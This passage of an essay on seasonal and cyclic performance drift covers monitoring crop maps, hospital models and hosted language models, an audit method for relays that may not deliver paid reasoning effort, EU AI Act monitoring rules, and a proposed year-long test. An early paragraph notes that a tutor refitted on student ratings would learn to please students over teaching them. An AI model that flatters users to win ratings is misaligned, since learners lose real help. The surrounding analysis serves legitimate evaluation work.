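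Another difference is that crop maps eventually get labels, though late, while nobody ever establishes whether most chatbot replies helped. Kobler and colleagues, for example, had no measure of how much their students learned. User ratings may be a poor substitute. In a separate set of conversations where students had rated each reply, Kobler and colleagues found almost no correlation between the ratings and any of their measures of productive use. An engineer who refitted a tutor on such ratings would be training it to please students, which may have little to do with teaching them.

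Broad training data helps with seasonal shift only when the input reveals the condition that has changed. The argument that general models need no lessons about seasons, because they have been trained on text from every time of year, is strongest for inputs such as exam questions, which are recognizable whatever the date. But nothing in a user's question would show that a provider had switched to a compressed model at busy hours.

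### Comparing like phase with like phase

The first practice carries over well where people know the calendar and the system stays the same from one cycle to the next. A hospital that compared the precision of its influenza flags with a yearly average would get an alarm every May, just as an alarm with a whole-year reference goes off every July in a farming region. *dashi* (2026), which presents a software library for detecting shifts in health data, recommends reporting performance by season and using alarm thresholds that allow for the season, but it doesn't measure how much this helps. Similarly, a university could compare one exam week with the last, so that a burst of short messages would not count as a fault.

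The practice partly applies to hosted language models. It suits load and speed, which follow a weekly cycle. For accuracy, Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading tests evenly over at least one full week. That is sensible even if the accuracy cycle they found is noise, because it takes little work beyond scheduling.

Comparing a system with a stored reference fails when the system itself may have changed since the reference period. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) studied relays, companies that pass users' requests on to a model's provider. Users can pay for a higher effort setting, at which the model reasons for longer before answering, but they cannot see whether the relay passes the setting on. For the same model and type of question, the accuracy gain from higher effort ranged from 0.07 to 0.26 across four dates. At low effort alone, the accuracy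 of Google's Gemini 3 Flash ranged from 0.71 to 0.87. When results vary this much, a stored reference is of little use.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compare the service with itself on the same day. Their program sends a question twice in random order, once at the effort the user paid for and once at a lower one. If the relay treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be the better one. The program starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets a fraction f of its current total on the paid answer each time. The total is multiplied by 1 + f when the paid answer is better and by 1 − f when it is worse, and stays the same after a tie.

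If the relay is cheating, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most one in twenty. With f = 0.5, eight wins in a row bring it to 1.5⁸ = 25.6, which is enough to conclude that the paid effort is real. This limit holds however often the auditor checks the total, so the method avoids the false alarms that accumulate when a program repeats an ordinary test.

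Six of the seven commercial relays that Zhang and colleagues audited failed on at least one model. A failure does not prove cheating, because seven of the 27 models they evaluated could not pass at all. The method also detects only a difference between the two requests. If a provider made its model worse at every setting, the paid answer might still be the better one, and the provider would pass the audit. To catch that, an auditor needs questions with known answers or a second model that stays fixed.

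### Refitting with memory of past phases

The RSV study is the best evidence outside farming for the second practice. But data from past seasons helped mainly until the new season had enough patients, and older winters helped less than recent ones.

Other hospital results are stronger evidence for fresh data than for memory. Williams and colleagues refitted their model on all the data to date, which cut the average bed error from 7.4 to between 4.0 and 4.5. Refitting twice a year worked as well as refitting four times. The bed error still rose over the six years, and they point out that data from a large recent change make up only a small part of a growing archive. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* covers 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, where a program monitored the data without labels and triggered updates to the model. The updates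 improved performance during the pandemic, for which no earlier season could have served as a memory.

Refitting a model fails where labels never arrive or where the model's own predictions have altered them. Customers who rent a hosted language model usually cannot refit it even with good labels. A university could instead save a set of instructions for exam weeks and reuse it each term, much as a farmer reloads the detector fitted to soybean. This requires no change to the model, but the tutor studies did not test it.

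### Claiming only the cycles observed

The third practice does not depend on what causes a cycle, so it transfers best. RSV in England shows why it matters. According to *Using machine learning to forecast peak health care service demand in real-time*, cases used to peak reliably around the end of November. Forecasts that relied on past seasons predicted a rise in the winter of 2020, but the next peak did not come until the summer of 2021. Although the cycle had been regular for many years, it depended on people meeting indoors as usual, which the pandemic interrupted.

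Farming has the advantage that people can't change when spring comes, whereas their actions can interrupt or abruptly shift the cycles in hospitals and universities, as happened in 2020. Claims about AI systems in these settings should include the conditions that kept the cycle regular as well as the number of cycles tested.

The studies in this section cover very different numbers of cycles.

| Study | Period covered | Full weeks | Full years | Measured |
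|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cummins-Mburu and colleagues | 15 days | 2 | 0 | Accuracy |
| Tschisgale and Wulff | 88 days | 12 | 0 | Accuracy |
| Nixon and colleagues | 1 year | 52 | 1 | Load and speed |
| Williams and colleagues | 6 years of tests | 313 | 6 | Accuracy |

Of the three studies of language models, two measured accuracy for less than a year, and the third covered a year without measuring accuracy. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues tested only once a day, so their main run in August 2026 could not have shown a daily cycle. Scores changed enough from day to day to alter the ranking of the best models, though with one run a day some of that change must be chance.

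*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* describes a hospital's tool for deciding when to order blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood. The tool showed no sign of drift from October 2021 to September 2022, although its training data contained no patients with COVID-19. This is evidence that some models need little seasonal maintenance. But the study covers only one winter, and by the reasoning used for the Swiss maps, the next winter is as likely as not to be worse.

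### Models that do not last a year

A crop-mapping network can stay in service for many seasons, but language models are often withdrawn sooner. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it. A model in service for that long goes through about 20 weekly cycles but less than half of a yearly one, so a warning about its second winter would not apply.

Model lifetimes vary widely, however. The GPT-4o version that Tschisgale and Wulff tested dates from August 2024 and was still answering questions nearly 15 months later. Li and colleagues found that older versions of open models stayed in use after newer ones came out. They suggest this is because companies keep a version they have already tested and built their software around. Those companies are the most likely to run one model through a full year.

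The application also lasts longer than the model inside it. A university's AI tutor may run on three different models in two years and face four exam periods. Staff can usefully record details of each exam period, such as the kinds of question and the length of messages, because these describe the students and stay relevant when the model changes. Records of the model's accuracy become outdated when it is replaced. For short-lived versions, daily and weekly cycles would matter far more than yearly ones, but the evidence of any effect on accuracy is thinnest for these shorter cycles.

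### What monitoring rules ask for

Kopanitsa writes that regulators stress continued monitoring of medical devices that use AI, but that existing frameworks focus on evidence from the time of evaluation and give little guidance on how to detect decline in routine use, particularly when labels arrive late. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to a product, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. Article 10 requires training data that suit the geographical, contextual, behavioural and functional setting of use, but neither article mentions the time of year.

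A provider could satisfy a duty to monitor a system over its lifetime with either seasonal results or one average per year, but the yearly average would hide a bad winter. The main US reporting rule for medical devices covers deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, so a model that became somewhat overconfident each January would seldom trigger a report.

Regulators who wanted to be more specific would have little evidence to build on. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, concludes that direct evidence on live monitoring after deployment is still limited and comes mostly from richer countries and from radiology.

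### A test that could settle it

For language models, researchers could ask a hosted open model a large, fixed set of questions every hour for at least a year, and ask a copy on their own machines the same questions. They should specify the daily and weekly cycles in advance, so that they test two frequencies instead of 88. If both copies showed a cycle, the method would be at fault. If only the hosted copy did, the provider's servers would be the likely cause, and a record of reply times would show whether the model did worse when the servers were busy.

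The number of answers needed is modest. The standard error of a wave's height is about

σ √(2/N),

where σ is the standard deviation of single scores and N is the number of answers. With σ at 0.26, as for the physics question, 35,000 answers give a standard error of 0.002. That is four answers an hour for a year, and it would reveal a wave that raised and lowered the score by a single point out of a hundred.

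For hospitals, the most informative design would use sites in both hemispheres. The respiratory season peaks around January in Pittsburgh and around July in Perth, whereas a new version of shared software or a change in coding rules would reach both at about the same time. Researchers could run two alarms side by side at every site, one with a whole-year reference and one with a same-season reference, and count how many false alarms each raised and how many real declines each detected. They could also compare a model refitted on the latest year's data with one that kept data from past winters. The study would need to run for several winters.
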